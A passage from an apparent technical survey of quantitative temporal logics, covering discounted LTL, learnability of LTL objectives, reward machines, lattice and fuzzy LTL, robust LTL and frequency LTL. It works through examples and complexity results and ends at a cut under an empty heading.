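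When t is 0, the weights never fall to t, and the automaton uses an ordinary LTL formula instead. This substitution is exact on any trace that ends in a repeating loop, which is enough for model checking because a finite automaton that accepts at least one trace also accepts one of this kind. The substitution can fail on other traces. For example, if the gaps between successive occurrences of p grow without limit, Fη p is positive at every position but comes arbitrarily close to 0, so G Fη p has value 0 even though the LTL formula G F p is true.

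The complexity depends on how fast the weights fall. For a threshold of 0.001, the automaton has to count to 687 with weights 0.99ⁱ and to 998 with weights 1/(i + 1). With exponential discounting, the problem is in PSPACE, as it is for LTL. The same automata partly solve the synthesis problem. If some controller guarantees a value above t, the method constructs one that guarantees at least t.

Adding the average operator ⊕½ destroys decidability, even with a single discounting function. On a trace that begins with i steps labelled a, the formula a Uη ¬a has value η(i), so the value encodes the count. Let A and B be two formulas that encode counts i and j in this way, and consider

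(A ⊕½ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ⊕½ B).

Its value is ½ − ½|η(i) − η(j)|, which is ½ if the counts are equal and less otherwise. With λ = 0.99, counts of 3 and 5 give about 0.490. A formula can therefore test whether two counts of any size are equal, the test needed to check each step of a two-counter machine. Almagor and colleagues encode a run of such a machine as a trace and reduce the halting problem to questions about the formula's value.

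Multiplying a value by a constant, as ◇λ does, causes no such problem. Averaging also causes none in the discounted CTL of de Alfaro and colleagues, where model checking still takes polynomial time.

### Learning when the transition probabilities are unknown

A reinforcement learning algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if, for any ε and δ the user picks, it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if the first k steps of a run, for some fixed k, always determine whether the formula is true. The formula p ∧ X p meets this condition, but F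 goal and G good do not.

The argument uses two environments with the same two actions. At every attempt, one action reaches the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess, so it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. An agent that does not know p therefore cannot tell how many samples it needs.

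Discounting removes this obstacle. In a similar example from Alur and colleagues, one action keeps the system safe forever and the other leaves the safe state with a small probability at each step. Let that probability be one in a million. Under plain G safe, always choosing the second action has value 0, since the system is certain to fail eventually. Under Gλ safe with λ = 0.99, it has value 0.9999. Both actions are now close to optimal, so the agent no longer has to tell them apart. That is reasonable if the designer expects to replace the system soon, but the resulting guarantee does not cover the requirement that the system never fail. Keeping plain LTL and supplying a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities also makes guarantees possible.

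*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed geometric LTL, or GLTL, in an earlier attempt to make temporal logic learnable. Each temporal operator has a fixed probability θ of expiring at each step. "Eventually goal" is true if the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "always good" is true if no fault occurs before then. The value of a formula on a trace is the probability that it is true. For a single F or G applied to a proposition, this equals the discounted value with λ = 1 − θ, so the three traces get the same grades as before. Conjunctions get different values because the operators expire independently. The best value for the contradiction above is 0.25 instead of 0.5, still at 69 steps.

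Littman and colleagues wanted specifications that designers could reuse in different environments. In their example, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The other leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal safely. The second action is the right choice for any p below 1. But with a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty for bad states leads the agent to choose it only if p is below 0.2. For larger p, the expected total penalty for getting stuck exceeds the penalty for the certain single visit, however large the penalty is set. Under the GLTL formula for the task, ¬bad U goal with an expiring until, the second action is better for every p below 1. The example counts only against rewards without memory, because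 a reward machine that records whether the agent has already entered a bad state would also work. The translation of GLTL into a decision process adds the same kind of record.

Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in GLTL was unclear. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, supplied a formal definition and proved that GLTL objectives are learnable. Their general condition, which is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, is that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that any two behaviours with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Plain G good fails this condition because two behaviours can agree for any number of steps before one of them has a fault.

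Strictly discounted LTL also meets this condition. Events after step T can change a formula's value by at most λᵀ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, 459 steps are enough to determine the value to within ε. Alur and colleagues' algorithm treats the task as one that ends after T steps, stores every label so far, and gives the formula's value as a reward at the end. This proves that learning is possible in principle, but the method is impractical because even one proposition gives 2⁴⁵⁹ possible label histories of length 459. The guarantee does not extend to Almagor and colleagues' version, which contains all of plain LTL.

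### Memory and reward machines

For plain LTL, there is always an optimal policy that uses finite memory. Alur and colleagues show that discounted LTL may have no such policy when the discount factors differ. In their example, the system stays in a start state for a random number of steps and then enters a state where p₁ holds. The agent decides how long to stay there before moving permanently to a state where p₂ holds. The formula is F G p₁ ∧ F p₂, with a smaller discount factor on the first F than on G and the second F.

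A longer stay raises the grade for F G p₁ and lowers the grade for F p₂, so the agent should balance the two. The initial wait reduces the first grade more than the second, so the best stay is longer after a longer wait. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is 74 steps after a wait of 1, 127 after a wait of 10 and 475 after a wait of 50. Since the wait can have any length, no policy with finite memory is optimal. But forgetting the exact length of a long wait lowers the grade only slightly, because after a wait of 50 steps even the best stay yields a grade of only about 0.005. For any ε > 0, some policy with finite memory comes within ε of the optimum.

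If all the factors are 0.99, the wait reduces both grades equally and the best stay is always 69 steps. Alur and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with finite memory always exists when the factors are equal, by compiling the formula into a reward machine whose discounted sum equals the formula's value on every trace.

The construction starts with the propositions and works up to larger formulas. The machine for p gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step if p holds at the first step, and 0 otherwise, so its discounted sum is 1 or 0. The machine for ¬φ replaces each reward c in the machine for φ with 1 − λ − c. The machine for Xλ φ gives no reward at the first step and then runs the machine for φ.

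For φ ∨ ψ, the construction runs both machines and assigns weights so that its total always equals the larger of their two totals. After n steps, each machine can add at most λⁿ to its total. Once one leads by at least that much, the other can never overtake it, and the construction drops the trailing machine. Dividing the lead by λⁿ lets a finite machine keep track of it, but only if both machines discount at the same rate. The until operator unfolds into a growing list of alternatives, and the construction drops those that can no longer give the largest value.

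For Gλ good with λ = 0.99, the resulting machine needs only two states. It gives a reward of 0.01 per step until the first fault and nothing afterwards. An agent can learn from it with any algorithm for discounted rewards. But after the first fault, the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't discourage a second. A designer who wants the agent to recover has to include that requirement in the formula.

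Alur and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy for every discounted LTL formula when the transition probabilities are known and the discount factors differ, and the question still appears to be open. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends discounting to several interacting agents. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains agents to satisfy LTL tasks quickly, leaves a fuller study of the connection with discounted LTL to future work. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) settles a related problem, the probabilistic version of deciding whether a sequence of rewards can have a discounted sum of exactly a given target.

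## Many-valued, lattice-valued and fuzzy temporal logics

LTL[F] and discounted LTL usually start from propositions that are true or false, and their operators produce the grades in between. In many-valued logics, the propositions themselves can take intermediate values. Such a value can mean several things, and the right truth tables depend on which meaning the specifier intends.

Suppose that p has value ½ at positions 0 and 1 and is false ever after. The value of F p depends on what the ½ stands for:

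- **Ignorance.** If p is "a packet arrived" and the log is unreadable at the first two steps, F p is unknown too, because the packet may never have arrived.
- **Disagreement.** If one of two witnesses reports a packet at each of these steps, the answer depends on who reports what. If the same witness reports both arrivals, the two still disagree about F p. If each reports one, they agree that F p is true.
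- **Vagueness.** If p is "the room is warm", the room is never more than half warm, so F p has value ½.
- **Partial fulfilment.** If p measures how much of a delivery arrives at each step, the two halves make a whole, and F p should be 1.

Vagueness differs from probability. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012) compares two statements about tomorrow. "There will be a power outage" may have a probability of 3.8%, which becomes 0 or 1 once tomorrow has passed. "The number of outages will be low" remains a matter of degree even after someone has counted them.

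### Lattices of truth values

To represent the disagreeing witnesses, we need truth values that record who accepts a statement. We can take these values from a lattice, which is a partially ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound, their join x ∨ y, and a greatest lower bound, their meet x ∧ y. Disjunction and F take joins, while conjunction and G take meets. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a lattice with maximum as join and minimum as meet, as do the five ordered truth values of Tabuada and Neider's robust LTL. Sets of witnesses also form a lattice, with union as join and intersection as meet. In this lattice, {a} and {b} are incomparable because neither contains the other.

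A De Morgan lattice also has a negation that reverses the order and satisfies ¬¬x = x and De Morgan's laws. It need not satisfy excluded middle, that x ∨ ¬x is true. Easterbrook and Chechik, in *A Framework for Multi-Valued Reasoning over Inconsistent Viewpoints*, point out that a single lattice can have more than one suitable negation. If its four values record which of two witnesses accept a statement (both, only the first, only the second or neither), negation must swap the middle two, and excluded middle holds. Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic for databases uses the same lattice, but its middle values mean that the database has received both "p is true" and "p is false", or neither. Each of these values is its own negation, so excluded middle fails.

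Easterbrook and Chechik use such lattices to merge the descriptions that different stakeholders give of a planned system. Recording who said what takes 2ⁿ values for n stakeholders, so they also offer smaller lattices, which lose information. With two stakeholders, a smaller lattice can record every disagreement as "maybe". If one accepts only x and the other only y, then x and y are both "maybe", and so is x ∨ y, although both stakeholders accept it. A lattice that records only majorities has a similar flaw. If one of three stakeholders accepts only x, another only y and the third neither, then x and y are both "majority false", and so is x ∨ y, although two of the three accept it.

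### Splitting one question into several

Multi-valued model checking computes the meet of a formula's values over all traces of a system. The simplest case has three values, with "unknown" between false and true. Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* describes a three-valued method that Godefroid and Glenn Bruns developed for programs too large to check directly. An algorithm replaces the program with a smaller model, in which some facts are unknown, and then runs two ordinary checks.

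The method first pushes negations inwards until they apply only to propositions, and treats each ¬p as a new proposition. A pessimistic check then replaces every unknown value with false, and an optimistic check replaces every unknown value with true. The formula is true of the program if it passes the pessimistic check, and false if it fails the optimistic one. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the model needs more detail.

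The method treats p and ¬p as unrelated, so when p is unknown it evaluates p ∨ ¬p as unknown, even though the formula is true whether p is true or false. A "thorough" semantics avoids this by considering every way of replacing the unknown values with true or false, but for LTL it raises the complexity from PSPACE to doubly exponential time.

Larger lattices split in a similar way. In *Latticed-LTL Synthesis in the Presence of Noisy Inputs*, Almagor and Kupferman consider G (req → F grant) for three agents, a, b and c, who see the same system differently. Each entry below lists the agents for whom the statement is true.

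| Position | req | grant | F grant | req → F grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c | none | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 1 | none | a | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | c | b, c | b, c | a, b, c |
| 3 | b | none | none | a, c |
| 4 onwards | none | none | none | a, b, c |

The intersection of the sets in the last column is {a, c}, which is the value of the formula. Evaluating the formula in ordinary LTL for each agent separately gives the same result. The formula is true for a and c, but false for b, who sees an unanswered request at position 3.

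In a general lattice, the join-irreducible elements take the place of the individual agents. These are the elements, other than the lowest, that are not joins of smaller elements. Chechik, Devereux and colleagues, in *Efficient Multiple-Valued Model-Checking Using Lattice Representations*, compare them to prime factors, because in a finite distributive lattice, where ∧ and ∨ distribute over each other, every element is the join of the join-irreducible elements below it. If j is join-irreducible in such a lattice, x ∨ y is at least j exactly when x or y is, and x ∧ y is at least j exactly when both are. The statement "the value is at least j" therefore obeys the ordinary Boolean rules for ∧, ∨ and the temporal operators.

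Negation can change the threshold. On a scale from 1 to 10 with ¬x = 11 − x, ¬φ is at least 8 exactly when φ is not at least 4. Pushing negations inwards first avoids this.

The reduction needs one Boolean question for each join-irreducible element of the lattice. With three agents, there are eight values but only three questions, while a ten-point scale needs nine questions. A lattice that pairs two three-valued opinions has nine values but needs only four questions. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) describes the reduction as producing linearly many classical problems. Chechik and colleagues accept that finitely many truth values therefore add no expressive power to the modelling. The practical benefit is that the models are often much smaller than the equivalent Boolean ones. *Multi-Valued Symbolic Model-Checking* presents XChek, a tool for checking such models directly.

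### Lattice automata and synthesis

In *Lattice Automata*, Kupferman and Lustig put lattice elements on the transitions of an automaton. The value of a run is the meet of the elements along it and an acceptance value, and the value of a trace is the join of the values of its runs. These automata also split into Boolean automata. The one for j keeps only the transitions and accepting states with values of at least j, and it accepts exactly the traces with value at least j.

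Determinising a lattice automaton on finite traces can take mⁿ states for n original states and m lattice elements, compared with 2ⁿ in the Boolean case, because each new state must record the best value with which a run could have reached each original state. Model checking for latticed LTL, which is LTL with lattice values, is still in PSPACE.

The translation from formulas to automata has to change how it handles "eventually". The automaton for LTL[F] waits for a step at which the subformula reaches the required value. In the table, F grant has value {a, b, c} at position 0, but no single step has a grant for all three agents. Almagor and Kupferman's automaton therefore keeps track of which agents are still waiting for a grant.

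They also prove that if one controller can satisfy agent a and another can satisfy agent b, a single controller can satisfy both. The proof relies on outputs that can differ between agents, so it does not settle conflicts over an output that both must share. If a wants a door open and b wants it closed, the controller sets "open" to {a}, so that the door is open for a and closed for b. That may work for a display with two users, but a physical door must be in the same state for both.

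Ordered scales can express some genuine tradeoffs. In another of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, requests have an importance and grants a quality, both from 1 to 10. One formula is

G (req → ((X grant ∧ XX grant) ∨ (X grant ∧ 8) ∨ (XX grant ∧ 6))).

An important request should get a good grant at both of the next two steps. The constants cap the score at 8 if only the first step has a good grant, and at 6 if only the second does. Because good grants use a lot of resources, a second formula, G ¬(grant ∧ X grant ∧ XX grant), specifies that every window of three steps should include a low-quality grant.

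If a request of importance 10 arrives at every step, the conjunction of the two formulas can reach at most 6, for example by alternating grants of quality 10 and 1. A value of 7 would need grants of quality 7 or better at every step from position 1 onwards, which would limit the second formula to at most 4. The compromise is sensible, but the grade is coarse, because alternating grants of quality 6 and 1 also scores 6.

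### Three fuzzy conjunctions

Fuzzy logic gives vague statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Its conjunctions are usually t-norms, which are commutative, associative functions that never decrease when an input rises and satisfy x ∧ 1 = x. Frigeri and colleagues describe the three standard t-norms, with their disjunctions and negations. The lower half of the table shows which classical laws still hold.

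| | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ∧ y | min(x, y) | xy | max(x + y − 1, 0) |
| x ∨ y | max(x, y) | x + y − xy | min(x + y, 1) |
| ¬x | 1 − x | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − x |
| φ ∧ φ = φ | yes | no | no |
| φ ∨ ¬φ = 1 | no | no | yes |
| φ ∧ ¬φ = 0 | no | yes | yes |
| ¬¬φ = φ | yes | no | yes |
| ∧ distributes over ∨ | yes | no | no |

The first column shows Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic, which Adalat and Belardinelli extend with temporal operators for their reward monitors. It suits the example of the half-warm room, while the Łukasiewicz disjunction suits the example of the delivery that arrives in two halves. Gödel–Dummett logic combines the minimum with the negation in the product column, so φ ∧ ¬φ is always 0, but ¬¬φ no longer always equals φ.

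The minimum is the only t-norm that satisfies φ ∧ φ = φ. If a t-norm ∧ satisfies this law and x ≤ y, then x = x ∧ x ≤ x ∧ y ≤ x ∧ 1 = x, so x ∧ y = x, the smaller of the two values.

This law matters most for "always", which is a conjunction over all positions. Suppose φ has value 0.99 at every step. With the minimum, G φ is 0.99. With the product, it is the limit of 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 after 100 steps, 0.00004 after 1,000 and 0 in the limit. With the Łukasiewicz conjunction, each step subtracts 0.01, so the value reaches 0 after 100 steps. The product and Łukasiewicz conjunctions therefore give G φ the value 0 whether φ is 0.99 at every step or 0.01 at every step.

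The matching disjunctions have the opposite effect on "eventually". If φ is 0.01 at every step, F φ is 1 under both. Frigeri and colleagues state that F φ and G φ are equal exactly when φ is constant, but this holds only for minimum and maximum. At a constant 0.99, the other two pairs give 1 for F φ and 0 for G φ.

With the product or Łukasiewicz conjunction, G φ can be positive on an infinite trace only if the shortfalls from 1 have a finite sum. Shortfalls of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on give a grade of about 0.98 under both conjunctions. But a sensor that reads 0.99 instead of 1 at every step changes the grade from 1 to 0. The minimum is much less sensitive. Almagor and Kupferman prove that on a finite ordered scale, changing every reading by at most one level changes the value of any latticed LTL formula by at most one level.

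### "Soon" and "almost always"

Fuzzy connectives alone still treat timing as exact, so Frigeri and colleagues add operators for vague timing. These operators are controlled by a function η that starts at η(0) = 1, decreases at each step until it reaches 0, and then stays there. One example is η(k) = 1 − k/20 for k up to 20, and 0 after that.

The value of "soon φ" is the disjunction of the values of φ at later steps, each multiplied by a weight, which is η(0) for the next step, η(1) for the one after, and so on. If a single grant comes five steps after a request, "soon grant" has value 0.8 at the request. A grant more than twenty steps after the request has weight 0, whereas in discounted LTL the weight need not ever reach 0. The value also depends on the choice of disjunction. Grants ten and eleven steps after the request have weights 0.55 and 0.5. The maximum gives 0.55, but the Łukasiewicz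 disjunction gives 1, so two late grants count as much as one prompt grant.

The value of "almost always φ" is the best result, over all k, of ignoring k steps, taking the conjunction over the remaining steps, and multiplying it by η(k). On the bad-start trace from the beginning of the report, ignoring the ten bad steps gives "almost always good" the value 0.5. The rare-fault trace gets 0 because it has infinitely many faults, even though it is good 99% of the time. The late-collapse trace also gets 0. The operator limits the number of exceptions but ignores their frequency, although "almost always" arguably usually refers to frequency.

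A bounded version covers only a fixed number of steps. Over the first 1,000, the bad-start and rare-fault traces have ten faults each and score 0.5, while the late-collapse trace scores 1. Scores can be fractional even though "good" is Boolean. According to the abstract, the logic reduces to LTL when all events are Boolean, but the theorem also requires η(1) = 0, which rules out any tolerance for delays or exceptions.

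Related research uses possibility measures, under which the possibility that at least one of two events occurs is the larger of their individual possibilities. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) studies decidability and a complete set of axioms for a branching-time logic based on such measures.

### Why lattices cannot add or average

*Multi-Valued Reasoning about Reactive Systems* (Kupferman, 2022) treats finite lattices and arbitrary functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 as separate settings. Averaging two grades shows the difference. On an ordered scale, lattice operations return only the values they receive, negations of those values, and constants in the formula. Given 0.9 and 0.4, they can produce 0.1 and 0.6 by negation, but they can produce the average, 0.65, only if the specifier includes it as a constant.

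Even over an infinite lattice, a single lattice automaton can produce only finitely many values. Kupferman and Lustig note that any particular system, formula and automaton contain only finitely many lattice elements, and that the operations of a distributive lattice generate only finitely many more from them. A single lattice automaton, like an LTL[F] formula, therefore cannot compute the long-run average of "good", which can take infinitely many values.

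These logics cannot express sums in general, for a related reason. Joining a lattice value with itself leaves it unchanged (x ∨ x = x), whereas adding 1 to 1 gives 2. A specifier can imitate a sum up to a fixed bound by writing a separate case for each total, with a cap like the 8 and 6 above. For example, a formula can give 10 for no faults, 9 for one and 8 for two, but it must give the same grade to all totals beyond some point.

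## Degrees and frequencies of violation

Most of the languages so far need numbers from the specifier, whether weights, discount factors or degrees of truth. Two other approaches tolerate some failures and need much less input. Robust LTL needs only an ordinary LTL formula and grades the ways in which it can fail. Frequency operators need one easily understood number, the minimum share of steps in which a condition must hold.

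### The five values of robust LTL

Robust LTL, or rLTL, has almost the same syntax as LTL, but its formulas take five values instead of two. Tabuada and Neider derive these values by counting good and bad steps. Reordering the steps of a trace never changes whether G good is true, so only the numbers of good and bad steps can matter. LTL formulas built from F and G alone also cannot distinguish one bad step from several in a row, so all that matters is whether each number is zero, positive but finite, or infinite. On an infinite trace at least one of the numbers is infinite, which leaves five cases.

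| Value of G good | Bad steps | Good steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | none | all | a trace without faults |
| 0111 | finitely many | infinitely many | bad start |
| 0011 | infinitely many | infinitely many | rare faults |
| 0001 | infinitely many | finitely many | late collapse |
| 0000 | all | none | a trace without good steps |

The four digits are the LTL verdicts on G good, F G good, G F good and F good. Each of these formulas implies the next, so a 1 is never followed by a 0, and only five of the sixteen combinations can occur. The value 1111 counts as true and the other four as degrees of falsehood. This reverses the ranking of the three traces under discounted LTL, which put the late collapse first and the bad start last.

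Conjunction and disjunction are again minimum and maximum. Tabuada and Neider argue for the minimum by pointing out that any other t-norm sometimes gives a conjunction a lower value than either conjunct. If G p and G q both have value 0111, because p and q each fail at only finitely many steps, their conjunction should also have value 0111. Negation treats all failures alike, so ¬φ has value 0000 if φ has value 1111, and 1111 otherwise. F good can fail in only one way, so it has value 1111 or 0000.

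As a result, two formulas that mean the same in LTL can get different grades in rLTL. In LTL, G good abbreviates ¬F¬good, but in rLTL the longer version has only the values 1111 and 0000. Until has a similar problem. Suppose a robot must reach the office without first stepping on a decoration. In rLTL, ¬decoration U office gives 0000 both to a robot that steps on one decoration on the way and to one that never arrives. An equivalent LTL formula uses the operator "release", where φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. This formula, F office ∧ (office R (office ∨ ¬decoration)), gives the first robot 0111 and the second 0000 in rLTL. Specifiers therefore need to know which way of writing a requirement gives the grades they want, although they don't have to choose any numbers.

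### Small breaches of the assumptions

rLTL is mainly meant to improve specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system guarantees the following". In LTL, such an implication is true whenever the assumption fails, so if the environment violates the assumption even once, the system may do anything. Tabuada and Neider want a small violation of the assumption to allow at most a small violation of the guarantee. In rLTL, φ → ψ has value 1111 if the value of ψ is at least that of φ, and otherwise has the value of ψ.

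Consider a machine that must always be safe, on the assumption that it always has power: G power → G safe.

| Power | Safety | LTL | rLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| always on | unsafe at one step | false | 0111 |
| off at step 0 only | unsafe at finitely many steps | true | 1111 |
| off at step 0 only | never safe | true | 0000 |
| off infinitely often, on infinitely often | safe at finitely many steps | true | 0001 |

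In the third row, the machine is never safe. It still satisfies the specification under LTL because the power was off for one step, whereas rLTL gives it the lowest value. A designer can use a value below 1111 to see which weaker guarantee remains. In the first row, for example, the machine is at least safe from some point on.

The third row is an example from *Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021). The example contradicts Tabuada and Neider's claim that the first digit of an rLTL value is always the LTL verdict on the same formula. To recover the LTL verdict, Anevlavis and colleagues first rewrite each implication φ → ψ as ¬φ ∨ ψ.

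With only five values, the implication can only partly do what its designers promise. If the power fails for one step and the machine is then unsafe for a million steps, the value is 1111, because both numbers of violations are finite. If the power fails at one step in a million forever, the machine can be unsafe at all but one step in a million and the value is still 1111. The order of events doesn't matter either, so a power cut at step 1,000 excuses an unsafe step 0. Anevlavis and colleagues describe a stricter approach that limits the ratio of guarantee violations to assumption violations. Any reasonable limit would rule out the first two cases, but the designer has to define how to count errors.

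Tabuada and Neider call the requirement G (req → F grant) a litmus test for their logic, and the result is mixed. The requirement's lower values match established notions of fairness. A value of at least 0111 means that if requests recur forever, so do grants (strong fairness). A value of at least 0011 means that if requests arrive at every step from some point on, grants recur forever (weak fairness). Tabuada and Neider take this match as a sign that the logic is natural.

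Most people would call a server that never grants anything a complete failure, but rLTL can grade it less severely. If requests keep arriving with gaps between them, the formula has value 0011, the middle of the scale, because every step without a request satisfies req → F grant and so counts as a good step. If requests eventually stop, the value is 0111, the mildest failure.

### What robust LTL costs

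The automaton for an rLTL formula resembles the one for LTL[F]. It needs about 5ⁿ states for a formula with n distinct subformulas, compared with 2ⁿ for LTL, because each subformula can take five values. Tabuada and Neider show that, as for LTL, model checking takes time exponential in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the system, and synthesis takes doubly exponential time.

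One can also translate an rLTL formula into four LTL formulas, one per digit, and check them with existing tools. Implication complicates the translation because one digit of its value can depend on several digits of the two sides. For G power → G safe to have a value of at least 0111, three LTL implications must hold between the two sides, one for their "eventually always" versions, one for their "infinitely often" versions, and one for their "at least once" versions. Nested implications make the formulas grow quickly.

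Anevlavis and colleagues avoid most of this growth for a large class of formulas. These formulas may have one unrestricted implication at the outermost level, but any implication inside it must not contain "always" or "release" on its left side. Their algorithm checks the weakest digit first and stops as soon as a digit fails, so it needs at most four LTL checks. Each check uses an automaton with on the order of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ3ᵏ states, where k is the number of distinct subformulas that begin with "always" or have "release" as their main operator. The 3 arises because the automaton for F G φ needs up to three times as many states as the one for φ. For G power → G safe, with n = 5 and k = 2, the bounds are 32 states for LTL, 72 for each check and 3,125 for the general rLTL construction.

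More than 95% of the formulas in the Büchi Store, a public collection of LTL formulas, fall into this class when read as rLTL. The tool Evrostos implements the algorithm on top of existing LTL model checkers. Anevlavis and colleagues tried it on a model of an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must never engage unprompted as long as power and hydraulic supply stay normal. They planted a bug that made a pedal sensor miss some presses, and considered runs on which the supply assumptions fail finitely many times. An LTL check cannot expose the bug on such runs, because the requirement is true whenever its assumption fails. They report that the rLTL check showed the system to be non-robust and took slightly more computing time.

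The original synthesis method assumes a worst-case environment, so the controller it produces may achieve only a low value even when the environment makes mistakes that would allow a higher one. Anevlavis and colleagues point to later work on adaptive strategies, which exploit such mistakes and are no more complex than the usual ones.

Monitoring means judging a system while it runs, from the finite part of the trace seen so far. An LTL monitor for G good reaches its final verdict at the first fault. An rLTL monitor can rule out 1111 at that point, and it can rule out 0000 once it has seen a good step. But the other three values depend on the infinite future, so no monitor can tell the bad start, the rare faults and the late collapse apart. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) shows that some formulas are monitorable only in LTL and others only in rLTL, but in its experiments the rLTL monitors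 gave more information overall.

### Requiring a share of the steps

The other approach counts how often a formula holds. The frequency LTL of Bollig and colleagues relaxes the until operator so that φ U≥r ψ is true if ψ holds at some position j and φ holds at no less than a fraction r of the positions before j. When r = 1, this is the ordinary until operator.

The position j need not be the first at which ψ holds, and the frequency requirement can fail again at later positions where ψ holds. Suppose a trace starts with steps labelled c, b, a, a, b, b and continues with c forever. Then a U≥½ b is true because b holds at position 4 and a holds at two of the four earlier steps. The requirement fails for the b at position 1, which has no a before it, and for the b at position 5, where the share of a is only two fifths.

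Satisfiability is undecidable because this operator can compare two counts of any size. Suppose every step before a unique end marker has exactly one of the labels a and b. The formula (a U≥½ end) ∧ (b U≥½ end) requires each label to make up at least half of those steps, so a and b must occur equally often. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) uses this trick in a corrected proof that replaces the flawed original.

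Their formula describes a run of a machine with two counters. The trace represents each counter's value as a row of identical symbols, white before each transition of the machine and grey after it. Frequency formulas force the white and grey symbols to balance, with an increment or decrement making up for one missing symbol. Every comparison extends to the end of the run, so the argument works backwards. The last transition must balance, then the last two together, and so on until every transition is correct. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine can reach its final transition, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. The erratum also cites later work showing that far weaker logics are undecidable, including one whose only temporal operators are F and a "majority of past steps" operator.

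The trouble comes from exact counts over finite stretches, and a requirement on the long-run share alone avoids it, much as long-run averages did in the logics of Boker and colleagues. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) keeps the ordinary until and adds only G≥p φ, which is true if φ holds at a share of at least p of all positions in the long run. This share may never settle. If good and bad periods alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, the share of good steps swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Forejt and Krčál use the lower limit, so this trace fails a requirement of one half. *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský, 2015) offers a second operator that uses the upper limit, under which the trace passes.

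### Frequencies in decision processes

For a Markov chain, which is a decision process with only one action in each state, calculating the probability of a frequency LTL formula is no harder than for LTL. A finite chain almost surely ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Within that set, the long-run share of positions at which φ is true is the same on almost every run. To calculate it, multiply the share of time the chain spends in each state by the probability that φ is true from there, then add up the results. Forejt and Krčál's algorithm compares this number with p, replaces the frequency formula with an ordinary proposition and works outwards until only an LTL formula is left.

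Decision processes are harder, because an optimal policy may need infinite memory. In Forejt and Krčál's example, a network service cannot answer queries during maintenance, but it must undergo maintenance infinitely often and answer queries promptly with a long-run frequency of 1. A policy with finite memory either stops maintenance at some point or devotes a positive share of its time to it. A policy with infinite memory can meet both requirements by carrying out maintenance only on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, ... visit to the waiting state. The first million visits then include only 20 rounds of maintenance, and the share tends to 0. "Frequency 1" is therefore much weaker than "always", since it permits infinitely many failures as long as they become rare enough.

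Forejt and Krčál found an algorithm for decision processes when every frequency bound is 1 and negations apply only to propositions. Forejt and colleagues then allowed any bound, provided that no until appears inside an "always" or a frequency operator, though F may. Their method converts the formula into a deterministic automaton whose acceptance condition includes mean payoffs. Earlier translations produced only nondeterministic automata, because whether φ is true at a step can depend on later steps. Both algorithms take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, as for LTL.

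One of their formulas describes a cluster of servers, some of which forward requests and some of which process them. A server that forwards must satisfy

G≥0.99 (request → X (forward ∧ F confirmation)),

while a server that processes must handle requests within two steps with frequency 0.85. The whole formula has to hold with probability at least 0.95. The 0.99 is a share of steps within one trace, whereas the 0.95 is a share of traces, so a specifier can tolerate occasional faults on every run and total failure on a few runs as separate matters.

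The 0.99 is a proportion of steps, not of requests, and a step without a request satisfies the implication. If requests arrive at only one step in a hundred, a server that ignores all of them meets the requirement. The same weakness let an idle server reach the middle of the rLTL scale. Dividing by the number of requests, as Boker and colleagues do for average waiting times, would fix it.

All of these algorithms need the transition probabilities, and an agent that must learn them faces the obstacle from the section on discounting. The rLTL thresholds for G good are the LTL formulas G good, F G good, G F good and F good, and none of these can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Long-run shares have a similar problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a specification robust, in a different sense from rLTL, if an optimal policy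 for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the decision process is also close to optimal in the process itself. It shows that neither LTL specifications nor long-run average rewards have this property.

An estimate that misses the one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving the safe state, as in the earlier example, gives the risky action the same rating as the safe one. If the system can never return, always choosing the risky action actually leads to a long-run share of 0 and the rLTL value 0001. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, still lists a unified solution to the intractability of learning from LTL as future work.

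### Failures that get the same grade

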